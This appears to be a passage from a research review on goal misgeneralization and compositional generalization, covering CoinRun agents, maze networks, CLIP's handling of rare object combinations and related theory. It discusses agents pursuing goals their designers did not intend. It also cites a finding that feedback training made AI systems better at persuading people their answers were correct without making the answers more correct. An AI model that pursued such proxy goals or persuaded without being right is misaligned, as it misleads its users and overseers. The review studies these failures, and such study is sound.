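The method distinguishes the path to the wrong place from the aimless one, as intended. However, the researchers scripted these paths rather than taking them from trained agents, so the test shows only that the formulas work on clear cases. They acknowledge that plausible weights are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The formulas also don't apply to image classifiers, which give one answer per image rather than following a path.

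Shah and colleagues' definition also covers classifiers, which weakens the division between classifiers and agents. They list skin-lesion classifiers that relied on rulers in the photographs, and a pneumonia classifier that picked up which hospital had taken the X-ray. These classifiers detect rulers or hospitals well, so one can describe them as competently pursuing the wrong goal. By this standard, a network trained on the diagonal grid that always answers by colour is a case of goal misgeneralization.

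Failures on held-out combinations are harder to classify. The ResNets that saw between about 10% and 75% of combinations were arguably capable of the intended task, because their features still contained both factors. But to count as pursuing the wrong goal, their wrong answers would also have to fit some other goal, and a single alternative rule may not explain them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more recent definition of goal misgeneralisation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a study of whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly. They describe an environment by its causal structure and the set S of training conditions. Training is ambiguous between the intended objective U and another objective Ũ if, under every condition in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts optimally for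 U under the training conditions but, under new conditions, acts optimally for Ũ and very badly for U.

Their lemma concerns any training method that might produce any agent that is optimal in training. If training is ambiguous between U and an Ũ that leads to very different behaviour elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that misgeneralises, because an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U throughout training.

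Their example is an AI system that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's judgements. Even if every label in training is right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" fit the training data equally well. The two rules give different labels to code whose faults the engineer would miss.

The lemma partly supports each side. It requires the agent to be optimal for some objective under new conditions, which excludes any agent that has lost its skills, so the two failures are separate by definition in this framework. But the ambiguity behind the lemma also makes the diagonal grid unsolvable without further information. The lemma also shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Real training methods have inductive biases, so their selection among optimal agents is not arbitrary.

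Exact ambiguity is rare in practice, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers the approximate case. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and rewards run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so it loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, it can stop at the proxy policy when α is no larger than ε.

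Experiments in three grid games support this and show that 2% is not a general threshold. With standard training, agents needed about 1% of levels to be distinguishing ones in one game and about 10% in the other two. Methods that seek out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score needed fewer distinguishing levels because they replayed them more often.

### Whether the agent sees the coin

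The argument for two different failures assumes that the CoinRun agent could go for the coin but does not. The agent may instead fail to detect a coin in an unfamiliar place. In that case the failure would begin with perception, like the classifier's.

Behaviour alone cannot show which of the two failures has occurred. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a study of what it means for an AI system to intend an outcome, notes that the agent continues to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, and concludes that the agent did not intend to get the coin. But an agent that could not detect the coin would behave the same way.

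Evidence from inside the network is mixed. In an earlier study, Jacob Hilton's team examined a CoinRun agent with tools that show which parts of an image raise the critic's estimate. In ordinary levels the coin appeared to raise it, and one internal feature seemed to detect coins. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and no single feature responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. Several features responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, and confirmed that the agent from the earlier study also ignored moved coins.

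In a comment on the post, Hilton said he had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the analysis. The agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so more had changed than the position of the coin. The analysis had also used the moved-coin levels both to select which internal features to examine and to measure their effect, so it might have missed a coin feature whose effect had weakened.

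Hilton noted that the coin feature could contribute less to the critic's estimate for either of two reasons. The feature may respond less to a moved coin, which is a failure to see the coin, or later layers may give its response less weight, which is a failure to value it. He thought the cause was probably a mixture of both and suggested measuring them separately.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) come closer to an answer in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They paired an ordinary CoinRun agent with an expert trained on levels with moved coins. A third network learned on those levels when to let the expert take over. One version of this network received the screen image, and it called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other version received only the ordinary agent's internal representation of the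 image. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

The second version would have earned more reward by recognising coins, so its failure to do so suggests that the agent's representation did not contain them. Trinh and colleagues conclude that training discards whatever is not immediately relevant to reward. The evidence is indirect, however, because asking for help near ledges worked well enough that training may have put little pressure on the network to detect a faint coin signal. The representation also came from a late layer of the agent, and earlier layers may have registered the coin.

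In the cheese maze, by contrast, the network detects the object but sometimes fails to pursue it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Several of the network's internal channels track the location of the cheese, yet in some mazes the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. The paper describes the network as having several goals that depend on context.

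The view that the failures are different therefore fits the maze better than it fits CoinRun. If the CoinRun agent discards information about the coin before choosing an action, it resembles a network that reads colour and discards shape. But unlike the misreading classifier, the agent still has skills that carry it through the level in a consistent direction.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong and colleagues say their method, concept extrapolation, solves the CoinRun problem without new reward information. It aims to extend an agent's learned concepts safely to new environments. The algorithm is proprietary, but they describe what went into it.

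The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, mainly by going right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. In one version, a person looked at a typical image for each candidate and picked the correct one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels with that candidate as its reward. In a "prudent" version, nobody chose, and the agent maximised the average of the two candidates.

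| Agent | What it received beyond ordinary training | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right (no training) | nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | nothing | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | moved-coin levels without rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent with a human choice | the same, plus one choice between two images | 71.70% |

The improvement was partial, since the best agent still failed in more than a quarter of the levels. It also came from information that the standard agent never had. The levels with the coin moved are the missing cells of the two-by-two table. They carried no rewards, but they showed the algorithm that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places. The human then chose the goal the designers intended, as the shared-cause account would require.

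The same result also supports the view that the agent had kept its skills. The extra 100,000 steps are 0.05% of the 200 million in ordinary training, and an agent learning to pursue coins from scratch would probably have needed far more. Shah and colleagues ask whether a little tuning brings out the intended behaviour, and by that standard the agent was largely capable of pursuing the right goal. Armstrong and colleagues tested only one game, so it is unclear how well the method works with many candidate goals instead of two.

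### Colour and shape as goals

In their second maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random. They then tested it on new combinations of colour and shape, putting a yellow gem and a red line in the maze so that the agent could match the colour or the shape but not both. The agent could still find its way, and in 102 trials it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the route.

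Supporters of the shared-cause view can reply that this experiment is a factor-combination test in which the answer is a destination instead of a label. It involves no loss of skill and no confusion about what the objects are for. It resembles the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, who trained classifiers on confounded colours and shapes and found that they also favoured colour. If the same test can be run on a classifier and on an agent, results from one could plausibly be evidence about the other.

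*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a larger replication, complicates the comparison. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze of five by five cells. In their first experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting parameters and training levels. Most kept their skills and preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem.

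Their explanation is that the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can detect the yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid. To an agent that uses the green grid, a green line looks just like the line from training. An agent that uses the red grid can't detect the green line that way, but it can detect the gem. Training doesn't favor either grid, and changing the random seed was enough to change which one the agent used.

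The apparent preference for colour over shape was thus largely an arbitrary choice between colour channels. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape, which is another reason not to infer a general rule from the 89%. The maze task supports the claim that ambiguity between factors can produce a wrong goal, but it does not show that a classifier's preference carries over to an agent. It also raises a general problem for grids of factors, because the factors that experimenters vary may not be the ones the network uses.

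### From a game to general-purpose AI

Despite these open questions, CoinRun has become a standard illustration of how advanced AI could go wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts, uses it as an example of goal misgeneralization, one way a model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. For misspecification, another way, the report uses an example closer to a chatbot, in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly.

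CoinRun supports the mechanism in that explanation, since it shows that an agent trained with correct feedback can still learn the wrong goal. It does not show how often this happens in models trained on much more varied data. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that there is not enough evidence to determine whether the tendencies of current systems would grow into a loss of human control.

The two language-model examples of Shah and colleagues do not close this gap. In one, they gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each example had exactly two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked needless questions, such as what 6 was. This is a clear case of an unintended habit, but it came from a prompt rather than from training.

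In the other example, InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful, because it had seen few harmful questions in training. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have rewarded such advice, in which case the failure would be misspecification. Shah and colleagues add that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and that these are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

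## The view that web-scale data makes toy results uninformative

The agents and networks described so far learned from one game or one set of synthetic pictures, whereas a modern pretrained model learns from a large part of the public web. On the third view, results from the small systems are therefore a poor guide to the large ones. The premise is that more data and larger models should improve performance on unfamiliar inputs, including new combinations. Uselis and colleagues describe this as the dominant paradigm in machine learning.

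The objection makes three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Web data already contains most combinations. A blue heart is new to a network trained on eight cells of a grid, but not to one trained on billions of pictures.
- Broad training teaches models to recombine. A model that has handled enough different combinations learns the general rule and applies it to the rest.
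- Small networks lack the prior knowledge that decides such cases. On the diagonal grid, a network with random starting parameters has no reason to prefer shape to colour. A pretrained model that receives the instruction "name the shape" already has some grasp of what a shape is.

The claim about web data is the weakest part of the objection. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and each further factor multiplies the number by ten. Redhardt and colleagues, whose experiments are the best support for the objection, say that data collection can't keep up with this growth, and even simple pairs of nouns and adjectives are often missing from large image collections. Supporters can reply that users mostly ask for common combinations, but for less common ones the objection depends on models learning to recombine.

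### Tasks built from modules

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether networks learn to recombine modules when they train on a small share of the possible tasks. They built each task from at most *K* of *M* modules. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32.

In the main experiment, each module is a table of weights, Θ. To make a task, the researchers scaled the chosen tables by strengths *z* between 0.5 and 1, added them, and used the sum as the weights of a small network:

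f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here x is a list of 16 numbers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a fixed table that produces the 16 outputs. A second, ordinary network received x and a description of the task and had to learn to output f(x).

The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks in most of these experiments. Performance on the held-out tasks improved as the total number of tasks grew, and the number of training tasks needed for a good score grew more slowly than that total. Given enough training tasks, larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise those tasks.

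A theorem suggests why size might help. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate any task family of this kind to within an error ε using a number of neurons that grows in proportion to

1/√ε + M.

Their proof builds such a network. It first adds up the scaled module tables, which takes about *M* neurons, and then multiplies the result by x. ReLU networks can't multiply directly, but

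ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4,

and a ReLU network can approximate a square with short straight segments. Going from 16 to 32 modules therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed when *M* is large, while the number of three-module sets rises from 560 to 4,960. A network that memorised every set separately would need room for all of them. The general rule thus becomes much simpler than memorisation as modules are added, and the researchers suggest that training tends to find simple solutions. The theorem does not prove this last step. It shows that a suitable network exists, and they leave open when training will find it.

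The form of the task description had little effect on the result. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out tasks (1 is perfect) across six kinds of description, including a sentence naming the modules and a set of worked examples.

Redhardt and colleagues then repeated the experiments in a grid world, where each module is a preference with its own reward function. A task combines several preferences, and the network has to choose the best moves for the combined reward. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing goals. The same pattern appeared as data and model size grew. On held-out combinations of preferences, accuracy was about 92% with simple descriptions and 82 to 84% with two scrambled ones.

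### Which combinations training must include

These successes required every module to appear somewhere in training and the training tasks to be connected. Two training tasks are linked if they share a module, and the set is connected if you can get from any task to any other by following these links.

An example with four modules shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the input x is a single number and the task network has two hidden units. Each module adds x, −x or nothing to each unit. Each unit then replaces a negative total with zero, and the output is the sum of the two units. The table gives two versions of the modules, listing the contribution to unit 1 first and unit 2 second.

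| Module | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | x, 0 | x, 0 |
| **B** | 0, x | 0, x |
| **C** | −x, 0 | 0, −x |
| **D** | 0, −x | −x, 0 |

The training data contains A with B, and C with D, for every value of x. Both versions give the same answers on all of this data, because C and D together put −x into both units in either version. Their answers would still match if training also included each module alone.

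But the two versions disagree when A is combined with C. At x = 1, version 1 puts both contributions into the first unit, where they cancel, so the output is 0. Version 2 puts them into different units, so the output is 1. More training on the same two pairs would not show which version is right, but a single example of A with C would.

In experiments with 16 modules, networks did badly when training left out one module and when the modules fell into two groups that never mixed. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones noticeably lowered performance.

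The diagonal grid fails this test because red square, green ellipse and blue heart have no value in common. The original CoinRun levels also fail it because the coin was always at the end of the level. The best evidence for the objection is therefore consistent with the shared-cause view, which also predicts that more data of the same kind will not help. The few levels with a coin elsewhere, which redirected the CoinRun agents, supplied one of the missing combinations.

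However, connected training data is not always enough. The grid with six of nine cells filled is connected, but the image networks that Uselis and colleagues trained on such grids still did badly on the missing pairs.

### A benchmark on which larger models did not help

Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026), in *COGITAO*, tested whether larger models are better at recombining what they have learned. Each task shows coloured objects on a grid, and the model has to draw the grid after a sequence of transformations, such as moving each object up and then rotating it. In one experiment, models trained on three transformations, singly and in pairs, with one pair left out. This training set is connected, because both transformations in the missing pair also appear with the third.

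Four kinds of transformer (the network design behind most language models), each with about a million parameters, drew between 17% and 81% of grids perfectly when the sequence was familiar, but none exceeded 0.1% on the missing pair. Models with 5 million and 25 million parameters did no better on missing pairs, and neither did a model trained on ten times as many images. In one run, 73% of the wrong grids matched what a sequence from training would have produced, but the share was 17% or less in comparable runs.

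The results most likely differ because of the number of distinct tasks. Three transformations give at most a dozen sequences of length one or two, and the extra images only repeated these sequences. Memorising a dozen rules is easy, so learning the general rule has little advantage. In the larger families of Redhardt and colleagues, even 1% of the tasks is thousands of tasks. The scaling experiments on COGITAO did not vary the number of transformations, so they don't test this explanation.

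In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch on simple pictures with controlled combinations of features. Generators trained on many combinations with few images of each did better than those trained on few combinations with many images of each.

The tasks also differ in kind. In the main experiment of Redhardt and colleagues, the modules are added together, so their order does not matter. In COGITAO, order sometimes matters, because rotating an object and then cropping its bottom side can give a different result from cropping it first. COGITAO's scoring is also stricter, since one wrong cell fails the whole grid. When Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues used only movements up, down, left and right, the model drew 30 to 51% of grids correctly for the missing pair. So the difficulty of the tasks matters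 as well as their number, and neither study shows how much variety harder tasks require.

### What pretraining adds

COGITAO also tested large pretrained models on versions of its tasks, with five worked examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems when the examples included the transformation sequence in question, but 14 of 50 when it had to apply an unseen pair. OpenAI's o3 fell from 19 to 4. Newer models may do better. These tests are not directly comparable with those on small networks, but Gemini solved 28% of the problems with new pairs, where the small networks solved almost none, so it learned something useful in pretraining, even though its score still fell by more than half.

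A model can succeed on a new combination without recombining anything. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, small models applied sequences of functions to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Some different sequences have the same overall effect on many strings. Models that gave only the final answer were 70% accurate when every test sequence had such a counterpart in training, and 4% accurate when none did. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained model, depended on these counterparts in the same way.

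The study found something similar with Llama 3 8B on predicting the output of real programs. Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions substantially when it included other programs that did the same job, and only minimally otherwise. The study therefore proposes calling a combination new only when its overall effect is new. Outsiders rarely know what a large model trained on, so its success on an apparently new combination could come from the breadth of web data rather than a general skill of recombining.

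Other results in the study support the objection. Models that wrote out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, even when models that gave only the final answer scored zero. Many current language models also reason in steps. But the study's step-by-step models also got worse as functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training, which is a gradual form of the coverage problem.

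Deployed language models also work inside a harness, the software that runs their tools and decides what text they receive. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, note that language models still combine familiar skills unreliably. They studied harnesses that let the model write code to split a long task into short pieces, each handled by a fresh call of the model. Each call receives a familiar kind of input, even if the whole task is new. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, the best such harness did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model on its own improved less.

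One of their tests chained together four tasks, so that each correct answer unlocked the next. A trained 27-billion-parameter model solved such tasks 97.5% of the time when they were given separately. If chaining added no difficulty, the model would have finished about 90% of the chains, but it finished 55.2%. Further training taught it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the system, which raised the figure to 77.5%. The shortfall on chains is evidence against the claim that broad training alone teaches recombination. The later improvement shows that a network's weakness may be smaller in a product built around it, which is a separate reason for caution about toy results.

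Another reason for caution is that toy tests disagree with one another. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) notes that benchmarks meant to measure the same ability rank models in different orders, which suggests that at least some of them measure something else. A poor score on one such benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a model of any size. The paper also cautions that its positive results do not show that enough variety in training would bring transformers to a human level.

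### What the objection must still show about goals

Even complete success at recombining would not determine which goal a network learns. Redhardt and colleagues gave every network a full description of its task. In the grid world, the description specified which preferences to satisfy, so the network never had to work out what its designers wanted. They list this as a limitation, since real task descriptions can be ambiguous or incomplete. The CoinRun agent had only its reward, which fitted both goals, so even if it could have carried out either one perfectly, the reward would not have determined which one it pursued.

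More data removes this ambiguity only if it includes situations where the goals conflict and the feedback favours the right one. The bound in the study of minimax regret depends on the fraction of training levels that distinguish the two goals, so using ten times as many levels doesn't change it if the fraction stays the same. Likewise, a million more labels from the engineer in the code example would not distinguish the two rules if every label was correct.

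Supporters of the objection can answer that pretraining lets an agent use instructions. A pretrained agent told to collect the coin has information that the CoinRun agent lacked, and it could use its knowledge of language to work out which goal the designers meant. This is an advantage at the start of fine-tuning, but the feedback may not preserve it. If the coin is at the end of every level during fine-tuning, following the instruction and running to the end earn the same reward, so the agent can learn to ignore the instruction without losing reward.

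To support the objection, an experiment would have to show that a pretrained model given this kind of confounded feedback still pursues the intended goal when the confounded factors no longer occur together. Researchers have run versions of this test on robot policies and on narrowly fine-tuned language models.

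## Whether large vision models handle rarely seen combinations

The web-scale objection is that web data already contains most combinations and that broad training teaches models to recombine the rest. Researchers can check both claims on CLIP because some versions were trained on public datasets with searchable captions. CLIP has an image network and a text network, and training brings each picture's vector close to its caption's vector. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the phrase, such as "a photo of a broom", whose vector is closest to the picture's.

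### Missing combinations in web data

LAION-400M contains 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Its makers designed it to resemble the private dataset used to train the original CLIP. Uselis and colleagues paired a set of adjectives with a set of nouns and checked which pairs occur in LAION-400M's captions. Most did not, and plausible phrases such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing.

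The grid probably overstates the gaps. Some cells, such as "electric cheese", describe things that hardly anyone will ever photograph. Captions also leave out much of what a picture shows, so the caption for a photo of a tiny seat may mention only the room.

Captions of everyday scenes also become rare when they must mention a specific detail. In a search of 10 million captions from DataComp-1B, another web dataset, *SuperCLIP* (2025) found 216 that mentioned both a cat and a car, but only 6 that also mentioned orange or grey. It found 367 that mentioned an animal and a tree, but only 2 that also mentioned playing. At the same rate, a billion captions would include about 600 with a cat, a car and either orange or grey. More data therefore provides more examples of everyday combinations, but each added detail cuts the count again, here by factors of 36 and about 180.

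Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked how often ordinary photographs contain combinations of objects that were absent from a CLIP model's training data (*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*). They used two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, and a list of 945 nouns from the captions. They counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture.

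Based on their captions, 17 to 44% of the test items combined objects that had each appeared in training but never all together. Based on the images, 89 to 98% did, because photographs contain many background objects that captions leave out. This count is strict because a scene with four objects is new if those four never appeared together, even if every pair of them did.

The objection's first claim is therefore false for these training sets, which ranged from about 3 million to 400 million pictures. It is closer to true for larger sets, since the share of new combinations generally fell as the training set grew, and some newer CLIP models have learned from more than two billion pictures.

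### Searching for unseen combinations

Wiedemer and colleagues then tested the second claim. They had CLIP rank all the photographs in the collection by how well they matched a caption, or rank the captions by how well they matched a photograph. A search succeeded if the right item was among the top ten. When the search started from a caption, CLIP did about as well on unseen combinations as on familiar ones. When it started from a photograph, CLIP did slightly worse on unseen combinations but still well.

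What predicted success was how often each object had appeared in training. For a test item with *n* objects, the researchers took the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If dogs appear in 1,000,000 training pictures and kettles in 10,000, the formula gives 100,000 for a picture of a dog with a kettle. It assumes that CLIP recognises each object separately. A search engine that first finds the pictures with dogs and then keeps those with kettles succeeds only if both steps work, so its probability of success is the product of the two steps' probabilities.

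Success rose steadily with this average, for both unseen and familiar combinations, and levelled off only where the best models were nearly perfect. The pattern held for two kinds of image network and for a model trained entirely on generated pictures. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects independently, even though certain objects often appear together in web pictures. They think rare objects limit CLIP more than rare combinations do, so training data should balance how often each object occurs.

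This is good evidence for the second claim, but it concerns an easy kind of combination. Two objects in a photograph usually occupy different pixels, as floor and wall colours do. The small networks of Montero and colleagues recombined those colours without trouble but failed on shapes and positions. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to the attributes of a single object. They are less sure about scenes with several objects, where a model has to keep track of which object has which attribute.

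### Accuracy and co-occurrence

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reach a less favourable conclusion about the same family of models. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M's captions by their pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of each word, and p(a, b) is the probability that both occur in the same caption. PMI is high when two words appear together more often than chance would predict.

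Suppose that, of a million captions, 1,000 include "broom", 20,000 include "kitchen" and 20,000 include "guitar". If the words occurred independently, "broom" would appear with each of the other two in 1,000 × 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 20 captions on average. If it appears with "kitchen" in 200, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3 in natural logarithms. If it appears with "guitar" in 2, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is about −2.3. "Kitchen" and "guitar" are equally common, so their PMIs differ only because of how often each appears with "broom".

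Qu and Xie built a test set, GenPairs, from 200,000 pairs of concepts, including pairs whose concepts never occur together in LAION-400M. One concept in each pair was an object from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption containing both concepts, and an image generator made a picture from the caption. They then tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object in the picture.

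Accuracy rose almost linearly with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97. CLIP was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, a relative drop of about 30%. Because accuracy is averaged over many images, the correlation does not mean that PMI can predict individual mistakes.

Two of their images show the effect on a single object. CLIP correctly named a music speaker shown with a cable (PMI −19.1), but it called a music speaker with melted butter dripping onto it a joystick (PMI −23.8). Qu and Xie divide their counts by the number of distinct words instead of the number of captions, which lowers every PMI value by the same amount, so only the differences matter. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of 4.7 means that "cable" goes with "music speaker" about 110 times more strongly than "butter" does.

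Qu and Xie compared four CLIP models that differed only in size, all trained on LAION-400M, and the gap shrank only slightly, from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger models did better when the training data covered enough of the combinations, and LAION-400M may not cover enough.

Some of the gap could come from the image generator, which may draw unusual scenes badly, as Qu and Xie acknowledge. This problem can be large. A later paper, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), used generated pictures with deliberately altered features and kept only the unambiguous ones. This left 88.9% of the pictures with altered colours, but only 36.4% of those with altered counts and 38.5% of those with altered spatial relations.

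Qu and Xie ran two further experiments that relied less on generated scenes. In one, they pasted a generated object covering at most a tenth of the picture into real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the main object still depended on the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.75 and an accuracy gap of 10 points.

In the other, they tested LLaVA, a system in which a language model answers questions about pictures using CLIP's image features. The gap was about 15 points on the open-ended questions of each of two existing benchmarks. The pictures came from those benchmarks, so the image generator cannot explain this result. Questions that combine unusual words may also be harder for other reasons, however. A version of LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private, showed nearly the same pattern, which suggests that different web datasets lack many of the same combinations.

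### Why the two results are compatible

Wiedemer and colleagues find that unseen combinations do little harm, while Qu and Xie find that unusual ones do a good deal. The studies define unfamiliar combinations differently. If two words each occur in 10,000 of 400 million captions, they would share 0.25 captions on average by chance, so it would not be surprising if they never appeared together. Wiedemer and colleagues would count such a pair as unseen, but Qu and Xie would give it a roughly average PMI, after a small correction to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

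Two words that each occur in 4 million captions would share 40,000 by chance. If they share only 400, Wiedemer and colleagues would count the pair as seen, yet its PMI would be 4.6 below what chance predicts. Comparing seen with unseen combinations could therefore miss an effect of low PMI, because pairs with low PMI can be in either group.

In a search, the caption names both objects, so each helps CLIP find the right photograph. In GenPairs, CLIP compares the picture with phrases that name only one object, so the other object can only distract it. The search task is also more lenient because the right photograph only has to be in the top ten, although Wiedemer and colleagues saw similar trends when it had to come first.

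The images also matter, because Flickr-1K and COCO-5K contain photographs of real scenes, so even their unseen combinations are plausible. GenPairs includes implausible scenes, such as a muffin balanced on a rifle.

Both results can therefore be true. Accuracy depends heavily on how often each object appears in training, and also on how well the objects go together, at least when CLIP has to pick out one of them. Neither study fitted both quantities to the same data, so they don't show how much each contributes. Together, the results give the web-scale objection mixed support. Broad training taught CLIP to recombine objects far better than small networks recombine shapes and positions, but CLIP still did measurably worse on pairs that rarely occur together.

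### A repair that did not transfer

Qu and Xie also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet photographs with small objects pasted in. On new photographs edited in the same way, the accuracy gap between low and high PMI fell from 10 points to 1. On GenPairs, however, the link between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

Qu and Xie suggest that the two test sets may measure different aspects of the model. A likely reason is that the fine-tuning rewarded ignoring small pasted objects, since the pasted object in the edited photographs was always small, added at random and irrelevant to the answer. That strategy doesn't help in GenPairs, where both objects are part of one scene and the caption was written to make both the focus.

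If this is right, it is an example of the ambiguity the shared-cause view describes. The rules "recognise objects whatever appears with them" and "ignore pasted objects" fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

### Pretrained models on dSprites

The experiments above use pictures of everyday things, but researchers have also run the toy tests on pretrained models. Uselis and colleagues did so by training classifiers on the features of CLIP, two models from the DINO family (which learn from pictures without captions) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

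In one test, they assumed exact linear factorization, solved for the vector of each factor value from two combinations per value, and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On dSprites, where they used only hearts and varied scale and orientation, they classified orientation correctly more than 90% of the time with at least one of the larger models. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2, a later member of the DINO family, did best on shape, scale and orientation.

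In a second test, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on the features and increased the share of combinations used in training. The table shows how accurately small neural networks trained on the features classified the remaining combinations in a set of abstract shapes that Uselis and colleagues designed to be harder to tell apart.

| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
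|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP (large) | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Every network improved steadily as the classifier saw more combinations, so pretraining did not remove the need for varied ones. With 93% of the combinations, DINOv2 did much better than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on these shapes (80.1%), but CLIP did only slightly better, despite training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The gain from pretraining therefore depends on the kind of pretraining as well as the amount of data.

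### What the features must look like

In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a network's features must look like for a simple classifier trained on some combinations to work on all of them. They required the classifier to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever suitable set of combinations it was trained on. For factors with two values each, they proved that each feature vector must then be a sum of one vector for each factor's value, and that changes in different factors must move it in perpendicular directions.

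An example with two factors shows why sums alone are not enough. The table gives two possible layouts of a network's features, with each image's features reduced to two numbers.

| | Right-angled layout | Slanted layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Red square** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Blue square** | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| **Red heart** | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| **Blue heart** | (4, 3) | (7, 3) |

Both layouts are exact sums. Changing red to blue always adds (4, 0). Changing a square to a heart always adds (0, 3) in the right-angled layout and (3, 3) in the slanted one. Suppose a classifier has to separate red from blue and the red heart is missing from training. Standard training approaches the dividing line with the widest possible margin on both sides. In both layouts, this is the vertical line where the first number is 2, halfway between the red square and the blue square. In the right-angled layout,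 the red heart's first number is 0, so the classifier correctly labels it red. In the slanted layout, its first number is 3, so the classifier wrongly labels it blue.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that two combinations per value are enough. That proof builds the classifier from the separate vectors for each value, whereas an ordinary classifier only maximizes the margin.

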